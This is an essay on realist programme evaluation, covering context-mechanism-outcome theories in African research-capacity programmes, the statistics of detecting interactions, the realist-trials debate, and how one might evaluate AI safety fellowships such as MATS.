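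Greenhalgh and Manzano found that many evaluators treat context as fixed conditions that are either present or absent when a programme starts. They prefer to treat it as relationships and pressures that change, sometimes because of the programme. For example, some centres that manage patients' referrals to specialists began by counting referrals. Health commissioners used the counts to open new services, and the centres then had to start deciding which patients should go to these services. Similarly, partners may need trust before they can work together, or they may develop it by working together.

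They make a similar point about time, with the example of a service for seriously ill young people moving to adult care. Having time mattered because staff used it to put the young person at the centre of the care. A university's policy of protected time may be worth little if students keep knocking on the door.

Pawson told Greenhalgh and Manzano that context can mean "absolutelybloodyeverything", so an evaluator has to decide which changes in context to follow. Policies and infrastructure are candidates, because they are outcomes in the first DELTAS theory and contexts in the second. The two theories could describe one university at two dates, and an evaluator who recorded its context only at the start would have an outdated record by the end.

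The role of ownership in the theory affects how a funder should spend its money. If leaders must be committed beforehand, the funder should pick universities whose leaders already are. If the programme can create commitment, the funder can choose more widely and give leaders more control. One DELTAS document proposed meeting vice-chancellors every two years to win them over.

An evaluator could find out whether ownership is part of the context or a mechanism by recording, before the award and every year afterwards, how much of its own money each university commits. Ownership is part of the context if only the universities that were committed at the start adopt the policies, and a mechanism if commitment rises after leaders gain control of spending and the policies follow. Mutua and colleagues interviewed the four designers in mid-2024, three years after the first phase ended, and their memories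 are unlikely to settle the order of events.

### Choosing which configurations to test

One of the 32 papers reported that when junior staff left for postdoctoral training, the colleagues who remained had to take over their teaching and administration. Mutua and colleagues listed this as an unwanted outcome in a draft theory. The designers objected that lecturers who do research teach better, and that applicants for research grants budget for the staff they need. Mutua and colleagues then removed the outcome, adding that in their own experience large programmes like DELTAS can pay for extra staff but small ones often can't.

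Removing it was probably a mistake, because the reason they give is a context. It would have made a good configuration, close to the one about the Australian clinicians' co-workers:

> Where a programme does not pay for replacement teachers, the remaining staff feel obliged to take the classes of colleagues who leave for research training, so they have less time for their own work.

This is worth testing because a funder could act on the answer by paying for teaching cover. The designers would instead expect teaching to improve as research grows, and timetables and student results would help to show who is right. The evaluator could also compare departments that had money for cover with those that did not. The designers were the wrong people to settle the question, since a head of department would know who took the classes.

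Political stability, from the third theory, is a weaker candidate. It may well matter a great deal, but a funder of universities can do little with the answer except avoid unstable countries. An evaluator who can afford 20 or 30 interviews will learn more by picking one or two configurations that have a believable rival and that a decision depends on than by asking everyone a little about all of them.

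### The realist interview

The second programme is the African Research Initiative for Scientific Excellence (ARISE, 2022 to 2026). The European Commission funds it, and the African Academy of Sciences and the African Union run it. Early-career African researchers receive grants to lead their own projects, and each is expected to recruit and supervise up to four master's students and two doctoral students. *Strengthening health research capacity for postgraduate trainees* (Mutua, Nakidde and Mukumbang, 2025) examines how the programme works for these students.

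They drafted an initial theory from six programme documents, which again contained no explicit mechanisms, and revised it after focus groups and interviews. They tested it with evidence from 19 people: the two researchers who led the projects, six of their collaborators, eight students and three representatives of the programme's partners.

In a realist interview, the evaluator explains the theory and asks the interviewee to correct it. Pawson and Tilley called this a teacher-learner cycle, because the evaluator first teaches the theory and then learns where it is wrong. Textbooks, by contrast, usually tell interviewers to hide what they know. *The Craft of Interviewing in Realist Evaluation* (Manzano, 2016) quotes one that recommends playing the "amiable incompetent".

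In her study of a policy to speed up hospital discharges, Manzano asked a nurse why one patient had gone to a nursing home, and described a theory that the policy was sending people into care too soon. The nurse thought he could have managed at home with three or four visits a day and another at night, but said he had been in hospital for a long time and was frightened of being alone. The theory had left out the patient's wish to feel safe. Only the nurse had described this fear, so the next step would be to ask the patient.

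The choice of interviewee depends on which part of the theory is in doubt. Manzano suggests starting with people who know the programme well, such as managers, and then going to front-line staff, who see obstacles and unintended effects. Participants know best what happened to them but often don't know how the programme was meant to work.

In a later ARISE study, *Theorising research publication practices among African university-based researchers*, Mutua, Otieno and colleagues (2026) asked nine researchers who had benefited from the programme to help draft a theory about publishing. The nine knew little of the thinking behind the design and talked about their own experiences instead. These accounts would have been more useful at the testing stage.

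Interviewees may agree with the theory out of politeness. The interviewers in *Insights Into How Digital Health Interventions Shape Outcomes for Emerging Adults* told young people with type 1 diabetes that the researchers thought the programme's information "helps participants gain more knowledge and skills". They then asked whether this matched the young people's experience, a question to which few people would say no, and asked for examples.

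*The Use of Vignettes to Improve the Validity of Qualitative Interviews* describes one way round the problem, which is to base the questions on the theory without naming it. Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo pass on another suggestion, that people first tell their story in their own words and the evaluator brings in the theory afterwards. Mutua, Nakidde and Mukumbang did this with the ARISE students.

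Offering two explanations at once may help even more. The interviewer could say that some students learned from a workshop how to write an application, while others already had the promise of a place, and ask which was closer to what happened. An interviewee who wants to be polite then has no reason to favour either explanation. Manzano also recommends telling interviewees that the evaluator is talking to others who may disagree with them, because they then tend to explain themselves in more detail.

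Most realist evaluators interview people, but few use realist interviewing. Of the 166 evaluations that Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo analysed, 161 used interviews, 53 used nothing else, and about a quarter included a survey. Only 28 of the 155 with individual interviews used realist interviewing. In nearly a third of the evaluations with interviews, the evaluators spoke only to people such as policymakers and staff, and in a fifth they spoke only to users or beneficiaries. The ARISE evaluators did well by comparison, because they put their theory to students, supervisors and partners.

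### What the interviews changed

The evaluators wrote one refined theory for each of two universities, which they call Case A and Case C:

| | Initial theory | Refined theory, University A | Refined theory, University C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The lead researcher can supervise enough students and has research partners within Africa; the institution has government funding for students | A research-intensive university offers extra training; there is demand for multidisciplinary research; students are committed and self-driven; their field has few jobs in Africa | The student is a junior member of staff with full funding, and the university protects time for doctoral research |
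| What students receive | Financial support, expertise and equipment | Training support, resources and opportunities | Training support, resources and opportunities |
| Response | They acquire the right knowledge and feel supported | They feel inspired, challenged and empowered, gain a sense of agency and have eye-opening experiences | They feel inspired, motivated, committed and empowered |
| Outcome | They become seasoned health researchers in Africa | Their skills improve, they win more funding and move from master's to doctoral study; some take jobs in the global North, which causes a brain drain | They produce more research and advance in their careers |

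The evaluators moved supervision and African partnerships out of the context because ARISE arranges them, and dropped government funding for students because ARISE supplies the money. This reasoning makes sense, but they did not apply it consistently. At University C, they list full funding as a context, even though a collaborator there described it as ARISE's own financial support.

Commitment is a context at University A and a mechanism at University C. Both could be correct, as with the leaders' ownership, because students may bring commitment with them or acquire it. But the lead researcher at University A had questioned at least one applicant about commitment before taking them on. If she did this with everyone, the project had no half-hearted students, so nobody could see how they would have done. Students who say that grit made the difference may be right, but they could only compare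 themselves with equally determined colleagues.

Several of the new responses are vague. When a student spoke of the skills ARISE had given them, the evaluators recorded this as empowerment, and then used empowerment to explain why skills improved. The initial theory's "right knowledge" had the same weakness, so the refined theory isn't much better on this point.

The interviews contain better material than the summary. A collaborator at University A described a master's student who attended a workshop on writing doctoral proposals, went on to submit a compelling application and won a doctoral place. That suggests a narrower configuration:

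> Where a university runs workshops on research proposals, master's students see what a strong application contains and believe they can write one, so they apply for doctoral places and win them.

The university's Faculty of Health provided the workshop, not ARISE. The student won a place in the same ARISE project, whose leader already knew her work and was looking for doctoral students. In a rival configuration, the leader wanted to keep a good student, so almost any competent application would have succeeded. To test which explanation is right, an evaluator could look at students who attended the workshop and applied elsewhere. If they did no better than students who had not attended, the workshop probably mattered less than the collaborator thought.

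### Trained for Africa, hired in Europe

ARISE aims to develop researchers who will work in Africa, and the initial theory included only that outcome. Students at University A described taking jobs in Europe, an unwanted outcome that is the most useful addition to the theory. One master's student thanked ARISE for "the skills to fly". A doctoral student thought the programme had achieved the opposite of its aim, because the benefit went to a continent that already had plenty of researchers.

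In the refined theory, the evaluators join all the contexts with "and", and likewise all the outcomes. Read literally, a shortage of jobs in Africa is one of the conditions for students to improve their skills. They could have written the second half separately:

> Students who gain research skills in a field with few jobs in Africa judge that their best prospects are abroad, so they take jobs in Europe.

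The same interviews also suggest a rival explanation. The master's student who left had presented work to visiting professors several times and called this a turning point. Perhaps meeting the visitors gave students contacts and made them want to work elsewhere, in which case some would leave even if there were good jobs at home. Or perhaps ambitious graduates in these fields leave with or without ARISE.

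Each explanation suggests a different response from the funder. If the cause is a lack of jobs, the funder could pay for research posts in Africa. If the cause is the contacts, the funder could invite more of the visitors from African institutes. If such graduates always leave, changing the training will have little effect. A representative of one ARISE partner said that there was no "silver bullet", and mentioned another scheme that gives grants to African researchers abroad who return. Political instability can also be a cause. One of the DELTAS designers knew two promising scientists who had left Burkina Faso for France because of it.

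At University C the students already had university posts, and the evaluators report no departures. The comparison between the two universities is only weak evidence that funders should train junior staff, who have a job to come back to, though that may be good advice.

### Two universities and what they could test

University A is in an upper-middle-income country and University C in a low-income one. One project was about innovation and the other was based in a laboratory. At University C, being on staff coincided with having full funding and protected time. Any of these might explain why the students' careers differed.

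The evaluators describe both universities as research-intensive and public, so they could not compare students there with students at other kinds of university. Their claim that a research-intensive university helps is plausible, but they never tested it.

The study of students left out a planned third project, Case B, because that project recruited no students. Mutua and Mukumbang (2025), in *Dynamics in implementing the Good Financial Grant Practice standard*, studied all three and give more detail. University B is a small private teaching university with about $700,000 in funding, 95 per cent from ARISE. University A has about $95 million and University C about $33 million. They also describe University C as "teaching- and research-based", so A and C may have differed more than the study of students suggests.

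University B would have been the best test of the claim about research-intensive universities. Its failure to recruit students is also an outcome to explain, because a funder can't use a theory built only from projects that recruited students to predict when a project will recruit none. A few interviews there about who had applied and what had put others off would have been more useful than the same number of extra interviews at University A.

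The study of all three universities shows how the same requirement can draw different responses. Before releasing the ARISE money, the African Academy of Sciences required each university to complete an assessment of how it managed grants. Where the university had little outside funding but an efficient central office, staff felt motivated, and the university updated its policies. Where it had a lot of outside funding and had already been through other funders' audits, staff resented the assessment and resisted some recommendations. At University C, the grants office still ran on paper. Its staff reported only that they had a management system, because they feared losing the grant, and the assessors scored the university at 94 per cent and rated it low risk.

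University C's staff later told the researchers about the paper system, so people can be more candid with an evaluator than with a funder. But the episode is also a reason to be careful with self-reports when money is at stake. The ARISE students and their supervisors depended on the programme too. Those who complained about the brain drain evidently felt free to criticise the programme, but they may still have been wrong about what caused their success.

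An evaluator could have checked some of what the interviewees said against records. For example, the leader of the project at University C said that one student had written two papers as lead author, one of them already published. An evaluator could have looked up the publication and compared the dates of the student's drafts with the dates when he had time off from teaching.

Manzano advises evaluators to choose their cases so as to test the contexts that they think matter. Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo found that evaluators rarely do. Of 111 evaluations that selected interviewees deliberately, only six gave a reason that came from the theory. Usually the evaluators picked people for their role in the programme or to get a variety of views. For ARISE, these additional cases would have tested the main claims:

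| Claim | Cases to add | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A university's extra training helps students to progress | ARISE students at a teaching university with little training of its own | They win doctoral places just as often |
| Students need to be committed at the start | Students who joined a project without any questions about commitment, some of them less keen | The less keen students do as well as the rest |
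| Protected time leads to more research | Junior staff with a full teaching load | They publish as much as staff with protected time |
| Few jobs at home drive students abroad | ARISE students in fields with plenty of jobs in Africa | They leave just as often |

To test the last claim, the evaluator would also need similar students without ARISE support, to find out whether the programme increases the number who leave. Even a handful of students in each group could show that a condition is unnecessary, but measuring how much it matters would take far more people and a statistical comparison. Mutua and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two cases, few participants and no quantitative data.

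The evaluators also point out that they could observe only short-term outcomes. No student had yet become a seasoned health researcher in Africa, but the evaluators kept this as a possible outcome because some students believed they were on the way. The same caution should apply to the brain drain. Someone who takes a job in Europe straight after a master's degree may return in five years with a doctorate, and interviews during the programme could not show whether that would happen.

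The later study of publishing by Mutua, Otieno and colleagues includes University B but does not use the contrast. Their initial theory was that when African researchers face pressure to publish in journals with high impact factors, training and money for publication fees empower them, so they publish more in such journals. (An impact factor measures how often other researchers cite a journal's articles.) The 19 researchers they interviewed largely agreed. They also said that universities promote people for the number of papers they publish, which had made some of the interviewees care more about quantity than quality.

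Mutua and colleagues concluded that the evidence refuted their initial theory, because pressure turned out to be a mechanism, not a context. But the predicted outcome did occur, at least by the researchers' own accounts, and for the predicted reason. The revised theory reclassified pressure and added an unwanted outcome. The evidence would have refuted the initial theory if researchers who felt empowered had published no more than before. Because Mutua and colleagues pooled the interviews from all three universities, they also could not check whether researchers feel less pressure where promotion depends less on the number of papers.

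## Testing a claim about context with numbers

To measure how much a condition matters, the evaluator must compare the programme's effect where the condition holds with its effect where it doesn't. The difference between the two effects is an *interaction*, and any claim that a programme "works where X holds" implies one. For example, researchers proposed an interaction when they suggested that arrest deterred men with jobs but not men without them.

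Take an invented fellowship in which half the fellows have mentors whose organisations are recruiting. The evaluator compares them with similar applicants whom the same mentors would have accepted if there had been room:

| | Fellows hired | Similar applicants hired | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor's organisation is recruiting | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Mentor's organisation is not recruiting | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
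| Everyone | 55% | 40% | 15 points |

The interaction is 30 − 0 = 30 points, and the evaluator needs all four hiring rates in the first two rows to calculate it. The fellows' rates alone, 70 and 40 per cent, could also arise if recruiting organisations attracted more employable applicants, who would have found jobs without a fellowship.

### From one place to another

The sums for the two cities with different shares of experienced supervisors followed a general formula:

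average effect = sum, over all contexts, of (share of people in the context × effect in that context)

The average effect here is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 points. If a funder copies the fellowship in a place where only a fifth of the fellows would have a mentor at a recruiting organisation, it should expect an average effect of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 0 = 6 points. To forecast this, the funder needs to know the effect in each context and the share of fellows in each context at the new site.

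The forecast of 6 assumes that the effects within each context stay the same and only the shares change, which could easily be wrong. If each recruiting organisation in the new place has one vacancy and three fellows, the effect there will probably fall well short of 30 points. If other local employers are hiring freely, fellows without a recruiting mentor may gain something too. Generative causation aims to explain what produces the 30 points, and an evaluator who knows this can better judge whether the effect will happen again.

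Effects in the formula must also be in percentage points. Suppose a programme raises hiring from 10 to 20 per cent in one context and from 40 to 50 per cent in another. Both effects are 10 points, so there is no interaction when they are measured in points. But the first is a doubling and the second an increase of a quarter, so an evaluator who used ratios would report an interaction. A funder who wants to know how many extra people get jobs should use points.

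### How many people it takes

Interactions are much harder to detect than average effects. Suppose there are n fellows and n comparison applicants, and the outcome has the same standard deviation, σ, in every group. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to stray by chance, is then:

average effect: √(σ²/n + σ²/n) = σ√(2/n)

effect in one half, with n/2 people on each side: σ√(4/n)

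interaction, the difference between the two halves: √(4σ²/n + 4σ²/n) = σ√(8/n)

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, estimating an interaction as large as the average effect with the same relative precision requires four times as many people. An interaction half as large requires sixteen times as many.

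If an evaluator compares 120 fellows with 120 similar applicants on a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50 per cent, σ is 0.5, and the standard errors are about 6.5 percentage points for the average effect and 13 for the interaction. At the 95 per cent level, the evaluator can't distinguish an estimated interaction of less than about 25 points from zero. The true interaction would have to be about 36 points for the evaluator to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

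The invented fellowship is an easy case because all of its effect falls in one half. The interaction is therefore twice the average effect, which offsets its doubled standard error, so the evaluator has about a 64 per cent chance of detecting either. If the effects were 20 points in one half and 10 in the other, the average would still be 15, but the interaction would be only 10, and the chance of detecting it would drop to about 12 per cent.

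An evaluator who tests each half separately can misread the same numbers. The standard error within a half is about 9 points, so an estimate of 20 is statistically significant and an estimate of 10 is not. But the two estimates differ by 10 points with a standard error of 13, which is weak evidence of any difference. The evaluator would therefore be wrong to conclude that the fellowship works only in the first half. The result also isn't evidence that context doesn't matter, since the true interaction could plausibly be anywhere from about −15 to 35 points.

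An uneven split makes the interaction estimate even less precise. If only a fifth of the mentors' organisations are recruiting, the interaction's standard error is two and a half times that of the average effect, or about 16 points. Fellows who share a mentor also share a context and much else, so 120 fellows with 40 mentors may provide less information than 120 fellows who each have their own mentor.

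Testing many contexts also raises the risk of a false positive. If none of ten contexts matters and the tests are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 per cent level. This is one more reason to pick one or two configurations and write them down before anyone sees the outcomes.

### Why the effect is there

If the evaluator does find the 30-point interaction, the funder will know where fellows get hired, but not why. Mentors who have watched a fellow work for months may trust that person enough to offer a job. Or recruiting organisations may have more money, so their mentors have more time to teach and the fellows leave with better skills. A copy of the programme would need mentors whose organisations are hiring if trust is the mechanism, but only mentors with time to teach if teaching is. Randomly choosing the fellows wouldn't settle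 which explanation is right, because nobody randomly chose which organisations were recruiting.

To tell whether skill or trust explains the extra jobs, the evaluator has to measure the response. Mentors could say privately, halfway through the fellowship, whether they would hire each fellow. At the end, outsiders could mark a piece of work from each fellow and comparison applicant without knowing which were fellows. If skill explains the extra jobs, fellows should produce better work, and employers who have never met the mentor should also hire more of them. If trust does, the extra jobs should mostly be at the mentor's own organisation, even for fellows whose work is no better than the comparison group's.

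Statisticians call one version of this *mediation analysis*. They check whether the programme changed the intermediate measure and whether its effect on the outcome shrinks once they control for that change. In *moderated mediation*, they check whether this happens in some contexts and not others. Both give weaker evidence than the random comparison itself. For example, mentors may place more trust in fellows who would have been hired anyway, and statisticians would then wrongly attribute those jobs to trust.

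### The dispute over realist trials

In *Realist randomised controlled trials* (2012), the British public health researchers Bonell, Fletcher and colleagues proposed building such tests into randomised trials. They wanted trialists to use interviews as well as numbers, and to test theories of how a programme interacts with its context instead of asking only what works. Their example was INCLUSIVE, a three-year trial of an anti-bullying programme in English secondary schools. The programme gave schools lesson plans, an annual report on their students' needs, an outside facilitator for the first two years, and training in restorative practice, in which bullies hear from their victims and make amends.

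Several leading realists, Pawson among them, objected in their reply, *Realist RCTs of complex interventions – an oxymoron* (Marchal, Westhorp and colleagues, 2013). They argued that any information about mechanisms is "lost in the aggregation process required to give RCTs their power". They also worried that trialists recruit such similar people and places that little context is left to compare.

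The debate continued when the INCLUSIVE team published a guide to the method, *The three stages of building and testing mid-level theories* (Jamal, Fletcher and colleagues, 2015). Van Belle, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *Can "realist" randomised controlled trials be genuinely realist?*, found that all but one of the mechanisms in one of the guide's tables were activities, the exception being "increased commitment of disengaged students". They also objected that a mediator is a measured variable between programme and outcome, whereas a mechanism is a power that nobody can observe directly, and that the team's separate lists of mechanisms and contexts lose the relationship between them. They added that randomisation and control limit a trial to testing a few simple configurations at a time. They accepted "theory-informed" trials but objected to calling them "realist".

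In *Realist trials and the testing of context-mechanism-outcome configurations*, Bonell, Warren and colleagues (2016) answered that random allocation is a practical way to make groups comparable and does not commit researchers to a theory of causation. Pawson and Tilley themselves had praised an evaluation of prison education that compared reoffending with the rate expected from past records. If that comparison was realist, it is hard to see why a fairer, randomised one would not be. Bonell and colleagues also denied confusing a questionnaire with a mechanism. In their view, answers about commitment to school are a crude, indirect sign of something real, and researchers can use them to test a theory.

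The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Van Belle and colleagues accept numbers as "indicators" that a context or mechanism is present, provided that a theory comes first. Their complaint about activities was fair, and the INCLUSIVE team later conceded the underlying point. In *Are realist randomised controlled trials possible?*, Warren, Melendez-Torres and Bonell (2022) say it was wrong to write that programmes introduce mechanisms into a context, since programmes introduce resources.

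The arithmetic of interactions supports Van Belle and colleagues on the number of configurations, but not for the reason they give. The limit comes from sample size, and an evaluator who compares groups without randomising them faces the same limit and also introduces bias.

### What INCLUSIVE found

After three years, students in the schools that received the programme reported less bullying, but no less aggression, than students in the control schools. The researchers had predicted that poorer students would benefit most, reasoning that school culture alienates them more. Warren and colleagues report no such difference, but the programme worked better for boys and for students who had already been bullied.

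The first attempt to trace a mechanism failed as well. The researchers had expected the programme to reduce bullying by improving how schools were run and how students saw their school, and by keeping students away from delinquent friends. After two years, only students' contact with delinquent friends had changed. Adjusting for all three factors did not reduce the programme's estimated effect on bullying.

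The team returned to the interviews and developed a narrower theory. In a well-led school with few urgent problems, staff and students could work together on the school's rules, and students would come to feel that they belonged. The team tested this with moderated mediation. In schools with good leadership, little bullying at the start and an inclusive ethos, a stronger sense of belonging at two years accounted for part of the later fall in bullying. Bullying also fell in the other schools, but belonging did not account for the fall there.

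An evaluator who looked only for an interaction could have missed this difference, because a programme can have a similar effect in two contexts through different mechanisms. A funder who assumed a single mechanism might cut the part that the second group of schools relied on. Warren and colleagues suspect that restorative practice produced the effect in those schools, but they couldn't test all their theories because the surveys had not measured every response.

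They also admit that many of these analyses were exploratory and not in the original protocol. The finding about belonging came after an earlier mediation analysis had found nothing, so it needs a second trial with the prediction written down first. Some of the mechanisms that participants thought most important had average or no impact, which should worry anyone who relies on interviews alone.

### Stating the configurations first

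A trial planned in Nepal goes further towards that. In *School-based group interpersonal therapy for adolescents with depression in Nepal*, Rose-Clarke, Sonmez and colleagues (2025) describe how they will randomly assign half of 48 schools to ten weekly group sessions led by trained lay people. They wrote five configurations before a pilot and revised them afterwards. They will measure the supposed response (hope, social support and control of emotions) five weeks after randomisation, before they measure depression, the main outcome, at 17 weeks.

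Their pilot also shows how little a small study can reveal about context. They had predicted that the therapy would work better in schools where teachers and students respect each other. The pilot suggested that it worked whatever the school climate, perhaps by making up for a bad one. But the pilot had only 161 adolescents in eight schools, far too few to rule out an effect of climate on how well the therapy worked. Split evenly by climate, a sample of that size can't distinguish an interaction of less than about 0.6 standard deviations from zero, even before allowing for similarities between students at the same school.

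Realists expect to change their questions as they learn, which is harder if everything is fixed in advance. *Improving Palliative Care in Residential Aged Care Using Telehealth* (2025), a protocol for a trial in care homes, describes its methods as "not truly realist-informed" because the team had to choose them before drafting its programme theories. The team plans to adapt the interviews as it goes. This seems reasonable, because interviewers can follow a new idea while the main numerical tests stay as written.

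Researchers still argue over the names. In a review of *Realist Trials and Systematic Reviews*, a book by three of the INCLUSIVE researchers, Reedy-Cooper (2026) distinguishes realist trials from realist evaluations, which she places towards the qualitative end of the range of methods. A funder can ignore the label and ask whether the evaluators predicted an interaction, measured the response and had enough participants.

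### A lottery near the cut-off

Some oversubscribed American charter schools choose their students by lottery, and researchers have used these lotteries to measure the schools' effect on attainment. Bonell and colleagues suggest that such a lottery could also test configurations. An oversubscribed fellowship could hold one too.

Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work? Nobody has run the study*, audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group. He proposes a less disruptive method, a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares applicants who scored just above the admission cut-off with those just below it, on the assumption that they hardly differ in ability. This uses old application scores and changes nobody's admission. But few people score near any one cut-off, so most programmes would have to pool their data, and they would need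 to record the same contexts. Fletcher, Jamal and colleagues (2016), in *Realist complex intervention science*, describe two reviews in which researchers hoped to compare effects across contexts but could not, because the original evaluations hadn't reported the necessary measures.

A commenter on the post wanted to go further and have MATS, a large alignment fellowship, choose one intake at random from its best applicants. Ryan Kidd, its chief executive, replied that this could be useful but probably not very valuable, for three reasons. Advanced AI may be only a few years away, so a slightly weaker cohort could do lasting harm, mainly by wasting the best mentors' time. Mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them accept anyone. And the most important results, such as new research organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

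Kidd then argued the other side, that MATS might be choosing fellows badly and could improve with little effort. Good evidence might persuade mentors to select differently, and a panel of experts could judge the fellows' research at the end of the programme instead of waiting for careers to develop.

The objection about mentors is the most serious, but a lottery need not override their choices. Each mentor could name two applicants they would accept for the last place, and MATS could draw one at random. The evaluator would then also know who would have mentored each losing applicant, and needs this to tell whether that applicant belonged in the "recruiting" context.

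How much this would lower quality depends on how well selectors can rank people near the line. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's first and later ratings of 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale. The average rating barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, so a gap of half a point between two applicants probably means little. Some programmes, however, don't have more good applicants than places. A commenter who has worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, described admitting everyone who passed a fixed standard and leaving places empty if too few did. A lottery there would either turn away people the programme had room for or admit people below the standard.

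Small sample size is a bigger obstacle. If 60 applicants drew lots for 30 places, the standard error would be about 13 percentage points for the average effect on hiring and about 26 for the interaction. One round could miss even a large average effect. Four such rounds would bring the evaluator back to 120 people on each side, enough to detect only a very large interaction. Kidd's expert panel might help, since a graded score usually carries more information than a yes or no, but the losing applicants would have to submit comparable work.

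A lottery of this kind would give a fair estimate of the fellowship's effect on people near the cut-off. It wouldn't directly measure the effect on the strongest applicants, because no sensible programme would put them in the draw. The ML4Good commenter thinks that the best three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to have entered the field without help. Both could be right, and the lottery can't settle the question. But a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places needs to know the fellowship's effect on people near the cut-off.

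Another commenter suggested consoling losers with a certificate saying they had been good enough. If fellows get jobs because employers trust the selectors' judgement, the certificate would give the comparison group part of the treatment, and the fellowship would look less effective than it is. An evaluator could test for this by giving certificates to a random half of the losers. If those with certificates got more jobs, that would show that employers value selection alone. The group is already small, and splitting it would leave too few people for a single programme to run this test, so many programmes would have to run it together.

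Even a large and well-run lottery could exaggerate what the field gains. Suppose 60 applicants win the draw and 60 lose, and employers would have hired 30 from each group if there were no fellowship. The fellowship then helps the winners take ten jobs that losers would have had. The evaluator finds that 40 winners and 20 losers have jobs in the field, an apparent effect of 33 percentage points, although the number of people working in the field has not changed. To find out whether this has happened, the evaluator has to ask employers whom they would have hired instead.

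## Evaluating an alignment fellowship

Nobody appears to have published a realist evaluation of an alignment fellowship. MATS would be a good subject for one because it shares more data than most fellowships. MATS (2026) has put 31 analyses of its applicants, fellows and alumni online. It ran them to decide how to select future fellows, but some of the data also bear on why fellows get jobs.

### What MATS supplies

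MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. The mentors work at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at government institutes and at non-profits. For the 12 weeks of cohort 10.0, in summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and a research manager. About three quarters of fellows stay on with funding for another 6 to 12 months.

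The support fellows receive changes from one cohort to the next. For winter 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, and fellows on technical projects can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, roughly four times the previous summer's rate. An evaluator who pools several cohorts is therefore combining fellows who had different resources.

Fellows can also tell people they got in. About 2,200 people applied for cohort 10.0. A language model screened out the weakest and graded the rest, about 600 went on to apply to particular mentors, and about 120 received offers, or roughly one in 18 of the original applicants.

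### Four explanations for the same job

Suppose a fellow starts work at an AI safety organisation six months after leaving MATS. Supervision may have made her a better researcher:

> Where a mentor has the time and experience to supervise closely, fellows learn from frequent feedback how to choose and carry out a project, so they do better research and employers hire them for it.

Or the employer may have been impressed that she got in:

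> Where employers have many applicants and can't easily judge them, they take a place at a selective fellowship as a sign of ability, so they hire fellows they would otherwise have passed over.

Or she may owe the job to someone she met:

> Where a mentor's organisation is recruiting, the mentor comes to trust a fellow after months of working together and recommends her to colleagues, so they offer her a job.

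Or MATS may have helped her make up her mind:

> Where people are unsure whether research suits them and have other good options, a few months of doing it shows them what the work is like, so some commit to it and others leave.

Each of these needs a different context and could turn out to be wrong in a different way:

| Explanation | Context it needs | Who responds | What would count against it |
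|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | The mentor has time and experience | The fellow | Fellows with attentive mentors improve no more than fellows whose mentors were usually busy |
| Credential | Employers have many applicants who are hard to judge | An employer who doesn't know the fellow | Employers invite just as many people to interview when the same CVs leave out MATS |
| Contact | The mentor's organisation, or one the mentor knows well, is recruiting | The mentor and the mentor's colleagues | Fellows' applications succeed just as often where the mentor knows nobody |
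| Fit | The fellow is unsure about research and has other options | The fellow | Fellows finish as unsure as they started, or those who leave had already planned to |

If a fellowship works by helping fellows find out whether alignment research suits them, a fellow who goes back to software engineering may be a success, because she has learned in three months what might otherwise have taken her two years. Evaluators who use the placement rate, the share of alumni who work in the field, would count her as a failure.

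The explanations can all be true at once. A fellow might get an interview because of the fellowship's name and pass it because of what she learned there. But a funder should spend money differently depending on which explanation matters most. If it is skill, the funder should buy more of the mentors' time. If it is the credential, a hard exam with a certificate might do nearly as much for far less money. If it is contact, the number of vacancies at mentors' organisations limits how many fellows can be hired, and extra fellows will mostly compete for the same jobs. If it is fit, a two-week trial for many people could be better than 12 weeks for a few.

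The context that the credential explanation depends on probably holds at the moment. Weronika Żurek, whose review of the field Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Employers therefore have many applicants to sort through, although a credential held by thousands of people may soon impress them less.

It's also possible that none of the four explains much and that fellows would have found the same jobs anyway. Thomas-Walters makes this point about the 30 per cent of alumni who told MATS in 2024 that they would have come without a stipend, since people that keen may well have got into the field without help.

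### What alumni credit

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 responded. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 named increased research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor, 13 one-to-one support from MATS staff, and 6 something else.

MATS concludes that connections and a stronger résumé "dominate the list" and that alumni name skill less often. Yet skill comes first in its own table. The conclusion depends on adding some of the answers together, and there are several ways to do that:

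| Answers added together | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Skill alone | 32 |
| Skill and staff support ("training") | 45 |
| Connections and mentor's reference ("contacts") | 45 |
| Résumé and mentor's reference ("credentials") | 51 |
| Résumé, connections and mentor's reference | 75 |

MATS seems to have had the last row of the table in mind. Contacts were mentioned 75 times and skill 32 times, which suggests that skill plays a minor part. But if staff support counts as training, training was mentioned as often as contacts.

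Adding mentions can also count the same person more than once. There were 126 mentions from 123 respondents, so some gave more than one answer. The 75 mentions could have come from 75 alumni, or from as few as 30 if everyone who named connections or a reference also named their résumé. The published counts don't show whether more alumni credited connections and credentials than credited skill. MATS could quickly settle this by counting the people who gave at least one of the three answers.

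Even the right count wouldn't separate the four explanations, because one answer can fit more than one of them. A mentor's reference might be evidence of contact, but if the mentor writes that a fellow has learned to run careful experiments, the reference is just how an employer finds out about her skill. A stronger résumé might have the MATS name on it, a published paper, or both.

Alumni are also the wrong people to ask about the credential explanation. They know that an employer invited them to interview, but they can only guess how the employer judged their CV. The Australian clinicians were in the same position when they described their co-workers' workload.

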